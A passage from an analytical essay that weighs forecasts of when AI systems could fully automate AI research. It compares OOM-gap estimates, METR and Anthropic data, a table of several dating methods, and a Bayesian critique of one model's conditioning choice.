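4. Going from 92% to 99% takes 1.4 to 4.0 OOMs in his model, compared with 3.7 to 10.4 OOMs from a starting share of 25%.

At 1.9 OOMs a year, the smaller gap would close between August 2027 and the end of 2028. But 92% is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 25 to 50% in January, and with the Anthropic index, in which Claude led 26% of the work in August. AI may be helping in ways the model leaves out, such as suggesting better experiments, or METR's estimate may be too high. Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

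Lifland and colleagues use several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

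The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model whose previous forecasts had made the new evidence unlikely. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

Keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up treats an uncertain estimate as if it were known. If METR was five times as likely to report such a figure when the speed-up was real as when it wasn't, the report would raise a prior probability of 4% to 17%. If METR was twenty times as likely, the probability would rise to 45%. Lifland and colleagues can reply that 4% was too low, and they are probably right. But they say they couldn't establish why their model was wrong, which makes its forecasts for the following months doubtful.

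They also tried requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, which gave later dates. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would be a very sharp acceleration, and some of it could be measurement noise. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but, barring a deliberate slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

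The deadline for Aschenbrenner's 2027 claim has not yet passed. If effective compute keeps growing at 1.9 OOMs a year from November 2026, automated research will arrive by the end of 2027 only if the gap is no more than about 2.1 OOMs. If the growth rate also doubles over the following year, the gap could be about 3.3 OOMs. Both figures are smaller than the 4 to 5 OOMs that Davidson and Aschenbrenner used for their own, differently defined gaps, but well within the range that remains plausible.
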